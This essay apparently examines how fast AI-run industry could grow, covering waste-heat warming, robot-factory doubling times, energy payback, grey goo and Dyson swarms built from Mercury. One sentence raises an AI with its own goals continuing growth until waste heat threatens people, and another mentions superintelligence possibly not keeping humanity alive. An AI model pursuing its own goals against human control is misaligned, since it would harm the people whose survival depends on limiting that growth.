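| Doubling time | Time to reach 5 × 10^15 W (3 K) | Further time to reach 2 × 10^16 W (12 K) |
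|---|---|---|
| 35 years (2% a year) | 280 years | 70 years |
| 2 years | 16 years | 4 years |
| 1 year | 8 years | 2 years |
| 6 months | 4 years | 1 year |
| 2 weeks | 16 weeks | 4 weeks |

If industry's power use grew by 2 per cent a year, people would have 70 years to adapt or cut back between 3 K of warming and the deadly heat of 12 K, but only two years if it doubled annually. The upper ocean takes several years to warm, so with annual doubling the temperature would lag a year or two behind the power. By the time anyone measured 3 K of warming, industry might already be using two to four times the power needed to cause it.

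### AI-directed workers and robot factories

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how industry might come to grow this fast. They call this an industrial explosion, a phrase that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had used a year earlier in Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, then robot factories to build more robot factories, and finally molecule-sized machines to take over manufacturing.

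AI could direct people before robots were good enough to replace them. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise them on the job and reorganise their factories. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better individual work would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again.

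The factor for firms looks high. It is based on top firms being about three times as productive as the average, but part of their lead comes from things like location and pricing, which AI could not copy everywhere. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, counts only about a third of the productivity gap between manufacturing plants as closable. The gain would also happen only once, since people can work only so efficiently.

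Robot factories could keep growing because they would also make their own workforce. A large set of mines, factories and robots would together produce all the parts for another such set, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Forethought used two methods to estimate that today's physical technology, run by plentiful AI, could double the number of robots in about a year.

One estimate of how fast industry could double starts from US manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (misprinted as billions in the original note). If all that output were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. AI management might make this two to four times faster.

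The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price covers only the wear on existing factories, and doubling the number of robots would require new factories. Including their cost raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheaper planning and design by AI lowers it to about one year.

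These figures are rough, and the note's appendix ends by suggesting a doubling time of "a few years" instead of one. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years when demand was high. A one-year doubling would therefore be faster than the best recent cases, though not by much.

Growth could also speed up, because products usually get cheaper as people make more of them. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in number, as in the economy as a whole, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next two six months. Energy use would then reach the 3 K level in five years instead of eight.

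### Manufacturing at the molecular scale

Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in under an hour, fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought puts the fastest doubling time that molecular manufacturing might reach at days or weeks, because flies and rats double that quickly even though they have brains and can carry out complicated behaviour. In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling.

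Animals show that fast self-replication is physically possible, but they do not build power stations or computers. Nobody has made a molecular machine that can copy itself and also make other products, so any date for this stage is a guess.

Forethought also argues that robots could reach such speeds before they ran out of energy. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or 10^16 W, could run 10^14 robots at 100 W each. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far, which leaves a lot of room for production to speed up with experience. However, the robots also need mines, factories and power stations, which already exist on a large scale. Total energy use can rise only about 500-fold before it reaches 10^16 W. At the learning rate used above, that would shorten the doubling time from a year to about six weeks, not to the few hours that Forethought calculates.

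### Growth rates from input-output tables

Binder's four-part series gives the most detailed evidence for annual doubling. Its method starts from reinvestment. Suppose $2 million of equipment can make $1 million of new equipment a year, after allowing for materials and wear. If its owners reinvest everything, the stock grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in ln 2/0.5, or about 1.4 years.

In a real economy, hundreds of industries depend on one another. Steelmaking needs electricity, power stations need steel, and both need machinery. Government input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others, and related tables record what buildings and equipment each industry has. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the mix of industries that lets them all grow together at the fastest possible rate.

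In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), Binder applies this method to 398 US industries in 2017, assuming that robots and computers replace all human labour but production methods stay the same. With construction delays and costlier mining included, the economy doubles in 9 to 14 months (a growth rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year), depending on how many hours a week its factories run. In an illustration where people consume part of the output, doubling takes 14 to 26 months.

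Today's economy grows far more slowly than a self-replicating one would because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and would have no workers for new factories. The cost of robots matters little. Binder assumes $30,000 each, but even if robots and computing were both ten times as expensive, the economy would double in just over two years.

An economy built for consumers could not immediately start doubling every year, because it makes too few machine tools and too little metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* (2026) models the transition and finds that energy production would take about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. If the remaining six doublings took 14 months each, energy use would reach the 3 K level about 13 years after AI became able to do all the work. Binder's own model therefore implies a wait of more than eight years.

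Binder finds that industry could double in four to eight months if it dropped methods chosen to save human labour. A 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, which suits an economy where robots are cheap and growth depends on machinery. Builders would also stop making machines that last 30 years, since industry would far outgrow them early in their working lives.

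Construction time limits how much such changes can help. If capital could grow at a rate r without delays, but each new factory takes L years to finish, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL).

With productivity r = 1 a year and a six-month delay, the growth rate g is 0.70 a year. If factories became ten times as productive (r = 10), g would rise only to about 2.65. Once growth is fast, shortening the delay raises g more than improving the factory does.

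### Ores and fuels

Binder argues that shortages of raw materials would slow this growth only slightly. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect on the economy. Copper is one of the harder cases, since the average ore now contains about 0.5 per cent copper, and miners in an economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15 per cent. They would then need roughly 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal.

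At concentrations below about 0.1 per cent, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could replace most copper wiring with aluminium, which makes up 8 per cent of the Earth's crust. Oil would run short much sooner, because quadrupling the economy would use up most of the reserves. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), doubling the economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years.

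This evidence covers an economy up to ten times the present size, but the 3 K level is 260 times present energy use. To reach that level, industry would have to rely mainly on abundant elements such as iron, aluminium, silicon and carbon. That is plausible for buildings, machines and power lines, but less certain for electronics, which use small amounts of many rare metals.

### Energy payback time

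Energy also limits the growth rate, because every solar panel or power station takes energy to build. Its energy payback time is how long it must run to produce that much energy. In a simple example from Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026), a panel that takes 100 MJ (million joules) to make and produces 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days.

If N such panels devote all their output to making more panels, they produce 10N MJ a day, enough for N/10 new ones. Their number therefore grows by at most a tenth per day. When new panels start contributing immediately, the number doubles in 10 × ln 2, or about seven days. In general,

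growth rate ≤ 1/(payback time), and doubling time ≥ 0.69 × (payback time).

No economy that runs on these panels can keep growing faster than this, even if labour, machines and materials are free.

For a solar-powered version of the present US economy, Binder finds a payback time of 1.6 years, which rules out doubling in less than 1.1 years. But today's panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designs a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick that robots would unroll and staple to the ground. A square metre takes 4.1 MJ to make and delivers an average of 40 W, or 3.5 MJ a day, so the film generates as much energy as it took to make in 1.2 days.

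The rest of the system takes more energy to make than the film. With cables, converters, batteries for the night and a 1,000 km power line, the energy payback time is 10.4 days. The shortest doubling time is 16 days after adding the energy to build the factories and the time to build them and process materials. Across several designs, with delays of up to 12 days at each step in the supply chain, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

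Better technology could not reduce these times indefinitely, because turning ore into metal means breaking chemical bonds, and thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for that. If every material took only its minimum, the 10.4-day payback would fall to 3.4 days. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum, and decades of effort have barely lowered that.

The 16-day figure is a lower limit for the energy system, not a forecast for the economy. It depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale and a battery catalyst that has worked for only hundreds of hours. Binder used the AI model Claude to estimate the size and construction time of the factories. He thinks robots and computer chips may take longer to multiply than panels because their supply chains are more complicated.

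A solar-powered industry would run out of land at about the same time as a fuel-burning one would overheat the planet. Solar panels yielding 40 W per square metre would need about 0.3 per cent of the world's land to supply humanity's present power, and after eight and a half doublings they would cover all of it. If the industry doubled every year, panels would spread from an eighth of the land to all of it in three years, displacing farms and forests well before they covered everything.

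### Replicators that consume the biosphere

Molecular machines might also take their energy and carbon from living things. The engineer K. Eric Drexler warned in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that tiny self-copying machines could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People came to call this scenario "grey goo". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how fast it could happen.

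Freitas puts the mass of all living matter at about 5 × 10^15 kg. If it burned like wood, at 19 MJ per kilogram, it would release about 10^23 J, equal to some 160 years of humanity's present energy use but only a week of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The true figure is probably lower, because Freitas applies the energy content of dry wood to living matter that still contains water. A 2018 census by Yinon Bar-On and colleagues also found only half as much carbon in living things. Correcting for both gives about 2 × 10^22 J, or less than two days of sunlight. An AI would therefore gain little energy by burning the biosphere, though it might want the land that living things occupy.

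If heat did not matter, replicators could multiply extremely fast. Freitas estimates that a machine of about 70 million atoms might copy itself in 100 seconds. The descendants of one such machine could in theory consume the biosphere in a little over two hours, provided they were already spread around the world.

Heat makes the growth of self-replicating industry much slower. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 MJ, and calculates how long the last doubling must take to keep the Earth's surface below a given temperature. His model starts from a surface temperature of 281 K.

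| Surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 320 K (47 °C) | 7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Replicators that work quickly are therefore easier to detect because they heat the planet, while those that work slowly enough to stay cool give people more time to find them. At 300 K, heat would start to slow the replicators when they weighed 0.001 per cent as much as all living matter, about 17 doublings and seven months before they matched its mass.

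The 20-month estimate for the coolest case looks too long. It implies about 5 × 10^23 J of heat, five times the energy Freitas finds in the whole biosphere, so the replicators would need another source such as sunlight. If they burned only living matter, they would release 10^23 J, which would take about four months at the same temperature. The last column of the table is a bigger problem for his argument, because efficient enough replicators could finish within a day with only 4 °C of warming. Freitas knew of no design close to this efficiency, but physics does not rule it out.

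Finding replicators is also easier than stopping them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, says defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected that a worldwide shield of defensive nanomachines would itself be too dangerous to use.

### Factories that do not replicate in the wild

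"Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a 2004 paper by Chris Phoenix and Drexler, replied to fears of grey goo. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarises its message as being that machines that do not replicate themselves can manufacture at the molecular scale more simply and efficiently. A replicator in the wild has to find food, digest many different chemicals, move around and carry its own instructions. A factory needs none of these abilities if people supply purified chemicals, electricity and instructions, and it stops when they cut off the supply.

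This makes an accidental release much less likely, since nobody needs to build a machine that can survive outdoors. Growth could still be fast, because such a factory could make another factory whenever its owner asked. According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology*, a tabletop factory could duplicate itself in an hour.

A whole industry could not double that fast, because collecting the energy to build a copy of itself would take days. At Freitas's 100 MJ per kilogram, a one-kilogram factory that copied itself every hour would need 28 kW, which would take 700 square metres of Binder's solar film, weighing 70 kg. If the factory also had to make the film, at the same energy per kilogram, the energy payback time for the factory and film together would be about three days and the doubling time about two. Binder similarly concludes that doubling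 in several days is conceivable for molecular machines that use their power where they collect it.

At that rate, industry would pass the heat limit within weeks even if no machine escaped. Phoenix and Drexler's reply therefore removes the risk of one kind of accident, but not the danger that owners, human or AI, will choose to keep building.

### What could slow the growth

Most of these estimates assume that machines can do every job. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that the slowest-improving tasks, which they call weak links, hold back total output. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He expects machines to do the remaining tasks by then.

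Twentyfold growth is only 4.3 doublings and, by the simple heat balance, would warm the Earth by about 0.2 K. With today's workforce, warming could reach the 3 K level only if people were needed for no more than one task in 260. A small set of jobs that only humans could do would therefore limit this warming quite well, as long as those jobs lasted.

Computer chips could also be a bottleneck. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* argued that advanced chip factories can't double every year because they are too complex and take too long to build. Binder answered that chips make up too small a share of physical capital to hold the economy back, but admitted he had not studied them in detail. His tables give averages for whole industries, so they might not show a shortage of one specialised machine.

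Some of the experiments needed to develop new technology cannot be hurried. Proving that a solar film survives a year outdoors, for example, may take most of a year. Forethought also expects some research to wait until industry has built enough equipment for it. These delays weaken the case that industry could double in weeks, which depends on new designs, but not the case that it could double every year or two with existing methods.

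People might also stop wanting more. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. The waste heat from a tenfold increase in energy use would warm the Earth by only about 0.1 K. If people controlled the machines and stopped growth near that point, waste heat would not threaten them. It would become a threat only if growth continued for some other reason, such as an arms race or an AI with its own goals.

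Regulation could stop growth earlier. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes it among nine arguments against a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Even growth at that rate, about 30 per cent a year, would mean doubling every 2.6 years and reaching the 3 K level in about 21 years. According to Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder, doubling would remain roughly annual even under heavy regulation. But the fastest cases in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* assume that AI eliminates regulatory delays entirely, and input-output tables cannot show whether voters will let robots build on their land.

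Binder doubts that governments could keep the robots banned, because a country that did so would fall behind one that allowed them. Competition does make a ban harder, but countries that needed imported chips or machinery could not simply ignore one. A forum user who shared the podcast version of that interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. That seems right, since the calculations don't address whether people would permit one.

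A limit on waste heat would need an international agreement, because each country would gain the full output of its own factories while the whole world shared the warming. Governments took 23 years to get from the 1992 climate convention to the Paris Agreement. If industry doubled every year, they would have eight years from the start of the growth to reach an agreement, and for the first five, waste heat would warm the Earth by less than half a degree.

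## Building a Dyson swarm from the planet Mercury

Waste heat limits the power people can use on Earth's surface to about 10^16 W, but collectors in space could keep multiplying until they captured most of the Sun's light. The usual design for this is a Dyson swarm, many separate collectors orbiting a star. The most detailed plan for building one uses the planet Mercury as raw material.

### Dyson's sums and the solid shell

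The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960 as a way to search for extraterrestrials. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, he argued that a growing civilisation might eventually surround its star, and that astronomers could look for the waste heat.

The blog post *No Dyson Spheres Found Yet* quotes Dyson's calculations. Population and industry growing at 1 per cent a year would increase a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would come to about 2,000 kg per square metre and form a layer two to three metres thick. Dyson thought this layer would be thick enough to live on and to hold the machinery for using the sunlight. Taking Jupiter apart would need about 10^37 J, which equals the Sun's total output over 800 years.

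Most of Jupiter is hydrogen and helium, which are poor building materials. In *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, the astronomer Brian Lacki (2016) assumes that a habitat needs 1,000 kg per square metre, about as much as the wall of a building. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a sphere of such habitats would weigh 2.8 × 10^26 kg, or 47 times as much as the Earth (Lacki gives 60). The four rocky planets together weigh only twice as much as the Earth. Uninhabited collectors could be far lighter, so later plans omit habitats.

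Many readers imagined a solid shell. According to a review by the astronomer Jason Wright (2020), Dyson replied within the year that a shell was "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a swarm of objects on independent orbits. A shell that does not orbit has to hold up its own weight against the Sun's gravity. For a thin shell of density ρ and radius R around a star of mass M, the compression in the material is

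stress = ρGM/(2R),

where G is the gravitational constant. An iron shell at the Earth's distance would be under 3.5 × 10^12 pascals, more than a thousand times what the strongest steels can bear. Making the shell thicker would not help, because its weight would grow as fast as its strength.

The shell would also drift. If the Sun were off-centre, the near side of the shell would feel a stronger pull per kilogram, but more of the shell would lie on the far side, and the two effects cancel exactly. Wright shows that the pressure of sunlight on the shell cancels too. Nothing would push a displaced shell back, so it would eventually hit the Sun. In *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, the engineer Colin McInnes (2025) found that a rigid shell can be stable around the smaller of two bodies that orbit each other. This does not apply to a shell around the Sun, which far outweighs all its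 planets, and McInnes did not account for the strength of materials.

A swarm avoids both problems. Each collector falls freely around the Sun, as a planet does, and supports only itself.

### Armstrong and Sandberg's plan

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) how soon a civilisation could gather the resources to launch probes to other galaxies. They propose starting with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Robots would use the power to mine rock and throw it into space with electromagnetic launchers. Factories would turn the rock into solar collectors, which would beam power back to Mercury so that the robots could mine faster.

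Some of the plan's figures come from measurement or physical law, while others are engineering guesses.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight at Mercury's average distance | 9,000 W per square metre | measurement |
| Mercury's mass | 3.3 × 10^23 kg | measurement |
| Energy to pull Mercury apart | 1.8 × 10^30 J | law of gravity |
| Share of sunlight delivered to Mercury as useful power | 1/3 | guess |
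| Share of that power spent on launching material | 1/10 | guess |
| Share of Mercury suitable for collectors | 1/2 | guess |
| Time to turn rock into a working collector | 5 years | guess |

The energy needed to pull a uniform sphere of mass M and radius R completely apart is 3GM^2/(5R). For Mercury this gives 1.8 × 10^30 J, the amount the Sun emits in 79 minutes. Dismantling Jupiter would take more than five million times as much.

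Mercury also has enough matter for thin collectors. A sphere at Mercury's average distance from the Sun has an area of 4.2 × 10^22 square metres. Half of Mercury's mass spread over that area would be 3.9 kg per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest using mirrors about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts, to focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells.

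"Eternity in Six Hours" calculates that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the loss in the last four years. The previous section's formula for growth with a construction delay, g = r × e^(−gL), gives much the same answer. A square metre of collector supplies about 300 W for launching material. Building another square metre takes 7.8 kg of rock, half of it waste, and an average of 5.5 million joules per kilogram. The first square metre can supply that energy in less than two days, or 222 times a year. With r = 222 and a delay L of five years, the growth rate g is 1.07 a year, and the swarm doubles about every eight months.

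Expanding the swarm from one square kilometre to a complete sphere takes 55 doublings, or about 36 years. The last rock leaves Mercury five years before the collectors made from it start working, so dismantling the planet takes about 31 years.

| Change to the plan | Years until Mercury is gone |
|---|---|
| None | 31 |
| Ten times less power for launching | 50 |
| One year to make a collector | 9 |
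| Twenty years to make a collector | 97 |

The timetable therefore depends mainly on the five-year delay, which is a guess. The delay covers mining, refining, manufacturing and transport, all without human workers. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) counts a similar 50 doublings from a first colony to a swarm, but Shubov expects astronauts to run the factories and Earth to supply the most complicated machines at first. Nobody has built a fully self-replicating factory, and Shubov thinks it may take technology that people cannot yet imagine.

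### Heat on Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation also leaves out the heat that this power would release on Mercury. The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that if the Sun's entire output reached the planet as heat, the surface would have to be about 97,000 K to radiate it away. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K, and the most heat-resistant materials known melt at about 4,000 K.

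Mercury's surface has an area A of 7.5 × 10^13 square metres. If each joule spent on lifting material releases h joules of heat on the planet, then dismantling it at a surface temperature T takes at least

time = h × 1.8 × 10^30 J/(σAT^4).

| Surface temperature | h = 9 | h = 1 | h = 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 121,000 years | 13,400 years | 1,500 years |
| 2,000 K | 7,600 years | 840 years | 93 years |
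| 4,000 K | 470 years | 52 years | 6 years |

The first column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's split, in which nine-tenths of the power goes to other work and losses, and assumes that all of this happens on Mercury. The middle column is thequantummilkman's case, in which the launchers turn half their energy into heat. The last column assumes that the factories are in space and the launchers are 90 per cent efficient. Even then, a plan that finishes in 31 years needs machines that work on ground hot enough to melt. The times would be longer still because Mercury's surface area shrinks as miners remove material.

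Heat limits how fast rock can be lifted from Mercury, but a swarm may not need much rock. If collectors weighed 100 grams per square metre and miners left the waste behind, the swarm would use 1.3 per cent of Mercury's mass. Launching it would take 3.8 × 10^28 J, about a fiftieth of the energy needed to launch the whole planet. At 1,000 K, the launch time falls to about 280 years with h = 1, or about 30 years with h = 1/9.

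Miners could also use asteroids, as thequantummilkman suggests, because they are small, cold and spread out and can shed heat separately. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10^21 kg, enough to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance with 57 grams of material per square metre. So the claim that a swarm could be finished within decades is more plausible for very light collectors than for those Armstrong and Sandberg describe.

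### Engines and scarce elements

The machinery that turns sunlight into electricity could weigh more than the mirrors. A complete swarm with an efficiency of one third would deliver 1.3 × 10^26 W. If the half of Mercury's mass not used for mirrors went entirely into heat engines, there would be 1.3 kg of machinery per kilowatt.

Shubov gives a weight of 4 to 5 kg per kilowatt for turbines that run on potassium vapour, plus 6 to 24 kg per kilowatt for the radiators. At 10 kg per kilowatt, the engines alone would weigh nearly four times as much as Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg's matter budget therefore works only if engines can be made at about an eighth of that weight, or if solar cells replace them. A solar film weighing 100 grams per square metre and converting 10 per cent of the light at Mercury's distance would weigh only 0.1 kg per kilowatt.

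The collectors also have to be made from elements near the surface. Mercury is about 70 per cent metal, but most of its iron is in the core, and only about 1 per cent of the crust is iron. The first collectors would probably have to use magnesium and aluminium from the crust. Shubov estimates that a simple method of extracting aluminium takes 80 million joules per kilogram. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with about that much energy for each kilogram launched, which is enough to extract the aluminium.

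Silicon is plentiful on Mercury, but making solar cells from it also takes carbon to purify it and small amounts of elements such as boron and phosphorus. Shubov reports that 1 to 3 per cent of Mercury's surface material is graphite, a form of carbon. Supplies of the rarer elements are less certain. Mirrors need few of these elements, but other equipment must still convert the light they focus into usable power.

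### A smaller swarm at Mars

In 2021 Jack Smith, an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, proposed a much smaller swarm in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*. Its 5.5 billion satellites would be built on the surface of Mars and launched electromagnetically into orbit around the planet. Curved mirrors on the satellites would focus sunlight on ground stations, which would turn 21 per cent of it into electricity and send the power to the Earth by microwave. Smith thinks construction could start by 2040 and that within fifty years the swarm could supply about 18 × 10^12 W, as much as humanity used in 2019. This schedule would require launching an average of 3.5 satellites every second.

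Smith prefers Mars mainly because it is easier to reach. A spacecraft needs to change its speed by 2.8 km per second to enter orbit around Mars, compared with 12.6 km per second for Mercury. Mars also has a thin atmosphere that helps slow landing craft, a crust that is 14 per cent iron, and temperatures that ordinary electronics can withstand.

The drawback of Mars is weaker sunlight, though Smith overstates it. Smith puts Mars at 1.88 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, but 1.88 is the length of the Martian year in Earth years. The correct distance is 1.52 times the Earth's, which gives about 590 W per square metre instead of 387. A collector at Mars therefore needs about 15 times the area of one at Mercury to gather the same power, rather than 23 times.

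Smith's abstract also gives the swarm's efficiency as 0.74 to 2.77 per cent of the Sun's output, but the swarm would supply about one part in 20 trillion of that output. It could not grow into a full Dyson swarm while orbiting Mars, because satellites stay in orbit around the planet only within roughly half a million kilometres. A disc of that radius receives about a millionth of the Sun's output.

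Smith's plan would roughly double humanity's energy supply, while Armstrong and Sandberg's would make humanity a Type II civilisation. Only the larger plan relies on machines multiplying for dozens of generations.

### Hot collectors and the transport of power

Mercury's strong sunlight also heats the collectors. A single dark panel there, radiating from both faces, settles at about 530 K (258 °C). In a complete swarm it would be hotter, because the heat that panels radiated inwards would fall on other panels. Only the outward faces could cool the swarm, and the temperature would be

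T = [L/(4πr^2σ)]^(1/4),

where L is the Sun's output and r is the swarm's radius. At Mercury's distance this is 632 K (359 °C), or 571 K if a third of the energy leaves for use elsewhere.

Silicon solar cells lose roughly 0.4 per cent of their output for each degree of warming, so they would produce almost nothing at 260 °C. Shubov describes devices that might work at 500 to 1,000 °C by using hot surfaces that emit electrons, but no working version of the most promising type exists. Builders could instead place the swarm farther out. A complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be at 394 K (121 °C), but it would need 6.7 times the area. A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would also affect the sunlight reaching the Earth.

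Mirrors alone could not deliver the power that Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs at Mercury. Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, explains that the second law of thermodynamics prevents any arrangement of mirrors or lenses from making an image brighter than its source. Focused sunlight therefore cannot exceed the 6.3 × 10^7 W per square metre at the Sun's surface. Over Mercury's entire surface, this limit comes to 4.7 × 10^21 W, about 1/80,000 of the Sun's output. To send more, the swarm would have to convert sunlight into microwaves or laser light first.

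These beams spread as they travel. To catch most of a beam of wavelength λ at a distance d, the transmitter's width times the receiver's width must be at least about 2.4λd. Sending 5-centimetre microwaves across the full width of Mercury's orbit would take a transmitter and a receiver each about 120 km wide. An infrared laser would need only about 500 metres at each end. These sizes follow from diffraction, but the share of power lost in conversion is a guess. Collectors with computers or factories attached could use their power on the spot and avoid most of the loss.

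### Collisions

The collectors would have to avoid one another at tens of kilometres per second. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates how long a swarm would last if its steering failed and its orbits became random. When the shell is about as thick as its radius, the average time before a collector is hit is roughly

collision time = (orbital period)/(2πF),

where F is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm covers. For a complete swarm at Mercury's distance, with an 88-day orbit, this is two weeks. If the swarm covered 1 per cent of the Sun, it would be about four years. Fragments would then destroy more collectors, as in Kessler syndrome around the Earth, and Lacki estimates that they could break up a complete swarm at the Earth's distance in little more than two days.

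Careful planning of the orbits can reduce the danger of collisions but not remove it, because any two circular orbits of the same size around the Sun cross twice unless they lie in the same plane. To avoid crossings, builders would have to put each tilted ring of collectors at its own distance from the Sun, with only a slight difference in tilt between neighbouring rings. Most of the space in the shell would then be empty. If builders added more rings than this arrangement can hold, they would have to time the orbits so that each collector passed through a gap in any ring it crossed.

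Armstrong and Sandberg do not consider this a major difficulty, since orbit designs exist and the collectors would have plenty of energy for steering. Lacki's result does not contradict them, because it describes an abandoned swarm. Jupiter's gravity would disturb a collector's orbit, but the main cycle of this disturbance takes about 150,000 years at the Earth's distance from the Sun, which leaves plenty of time for corrections. The need to steer a complete swarm constantly follows from physics, but the claim that steering would be reliable enough is a guess.

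### Collectors held up by light

Sunlight pushes on whatever it hits. Light pressure and gravity both weaken with the square of the distance, so they balance at the same mass per unit area everywhere around the Sun. For a perfect mirror facing the Sun, that is

σ* = L/(2πGMc) = 1.53 grams per square metre,

where M is the Sun's mass and c is the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors, at 3.9 kg per square metre, would hardly notice the push, since it is only 0.04 per cent of gravity. A bare iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs 8 grams per square metre, and if it reflected perfectly the push would cancel nearly a fifth of the Sun's pull.

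A mirror weighing exactly 1.53 grams per square metre could hover without orbiting. A complete sphere of such mirrors, called a Dyson bubble, would need only about a five-thousandth of Mercury's mass, and its parts would not cross paths. Mirrors this light are physically possible, since aluminium film can still reflect light at 15 billionths of a metre thick, when it weighs 0.04 grams per square metre. Building useful equipment that light is much harder. A panel that absorbs sunlight gets only half as much push from it as a mirror does, so it would have to weigh less than 0.8 grams per square metre.

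A hovering mirror is also hard to keep in place. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, finds that far from the star, a small push sends the mirror drifting away, because gravity and light pressure balance at every distance. Close to the star, its position is unstable. But in a dense cloud of mirrors, the inner ones block some of the light, so a mirror that drifts outwards loses light faster than gravity weakens, and falls back. The cloud's own gravity also helps stabilise it.

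That makes a self-stabilising bubble possible in a simplified model with small disturbances. Scattered light can still destabilise the cloud's outer edge. Mirrors deeper in the shade must also weigh less, because they receive less light. Lacki calls the hovering design elegant, but warns that it could fail if the mirrors became less reflective or stopped facing the right way. McInnes finds ranges of weight and distance in which orbiting collectors are stable, and suggests stacking their orbits in parallel planes to reduce collisions.

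### Upkeep

Even small failure rates would matter in a swarm this large. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have 4.2 × 10^16 collectors of one square kilometre each. If one in a million lost its steering each year, about 1,300 would fail every second. Other machines would have to catch each one, or move its neighbours aside, before it hit something.

Old collectors would also need replacing. If they lasted 25 years and weighed 3.9 kg per square metre, the swarm would have to recycle about 2 × 10^14 kg of material every second, roughly twice what humanity now extracts from the Earth in a year. Even at 100 million joules per kilogram, recycling would take less than a thousandth of the swarm's power, but the repair machines would have to work without serious interruption for as long as the swarm existed.

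## What a Dyson swarm would do to the Earth

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would lie between the Sun and the Earth and block all the Earth's sunlight. It would also radiate much of the captured energy as infrared, some of it towards the Earth. The Earth could therefore freeze or overheat, depending on where the builders sent the heat.

### How much energy people need

A human body runs on about 100 W, supplied by food. For 8 billion people that comes to 800 GW, the figure *If Anyone Builds It* uses in discussing whether a superintelligence would keep humanity alive. This is only about 4 per cent of the energy humanity uses now.

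Growing the food takes far more sunlight than that. The world has about 1.6 × 10^13 square metres of cropland, and the ground receives an average of roughly 190 W of sunlight per square metre, so about 3 × 10^15 W falls on cropland, nearly 4,000 times the energy in people's food. Plants use little of it. Clamons estimates in *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* that crops, managed forests and grazing land together absorb about 2.2 × 10^13 W for photosynthesis.

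Farms also depend on sunlight that falls elsewhere, because it warms the air and evaporates seawater that later falls as rain. The safest measure of what people need is therefore all the sunlight the Earth intercepts.

| What is counted | Power | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people | 8 × 10^11 W | 2 × 10^-15 |
| Sunlight falling on cropland | 3 × 10^15 W | 8 × 10^-12 |
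| Sunlight intercepted by the whole Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 W | 4.5 × 10^-10 |

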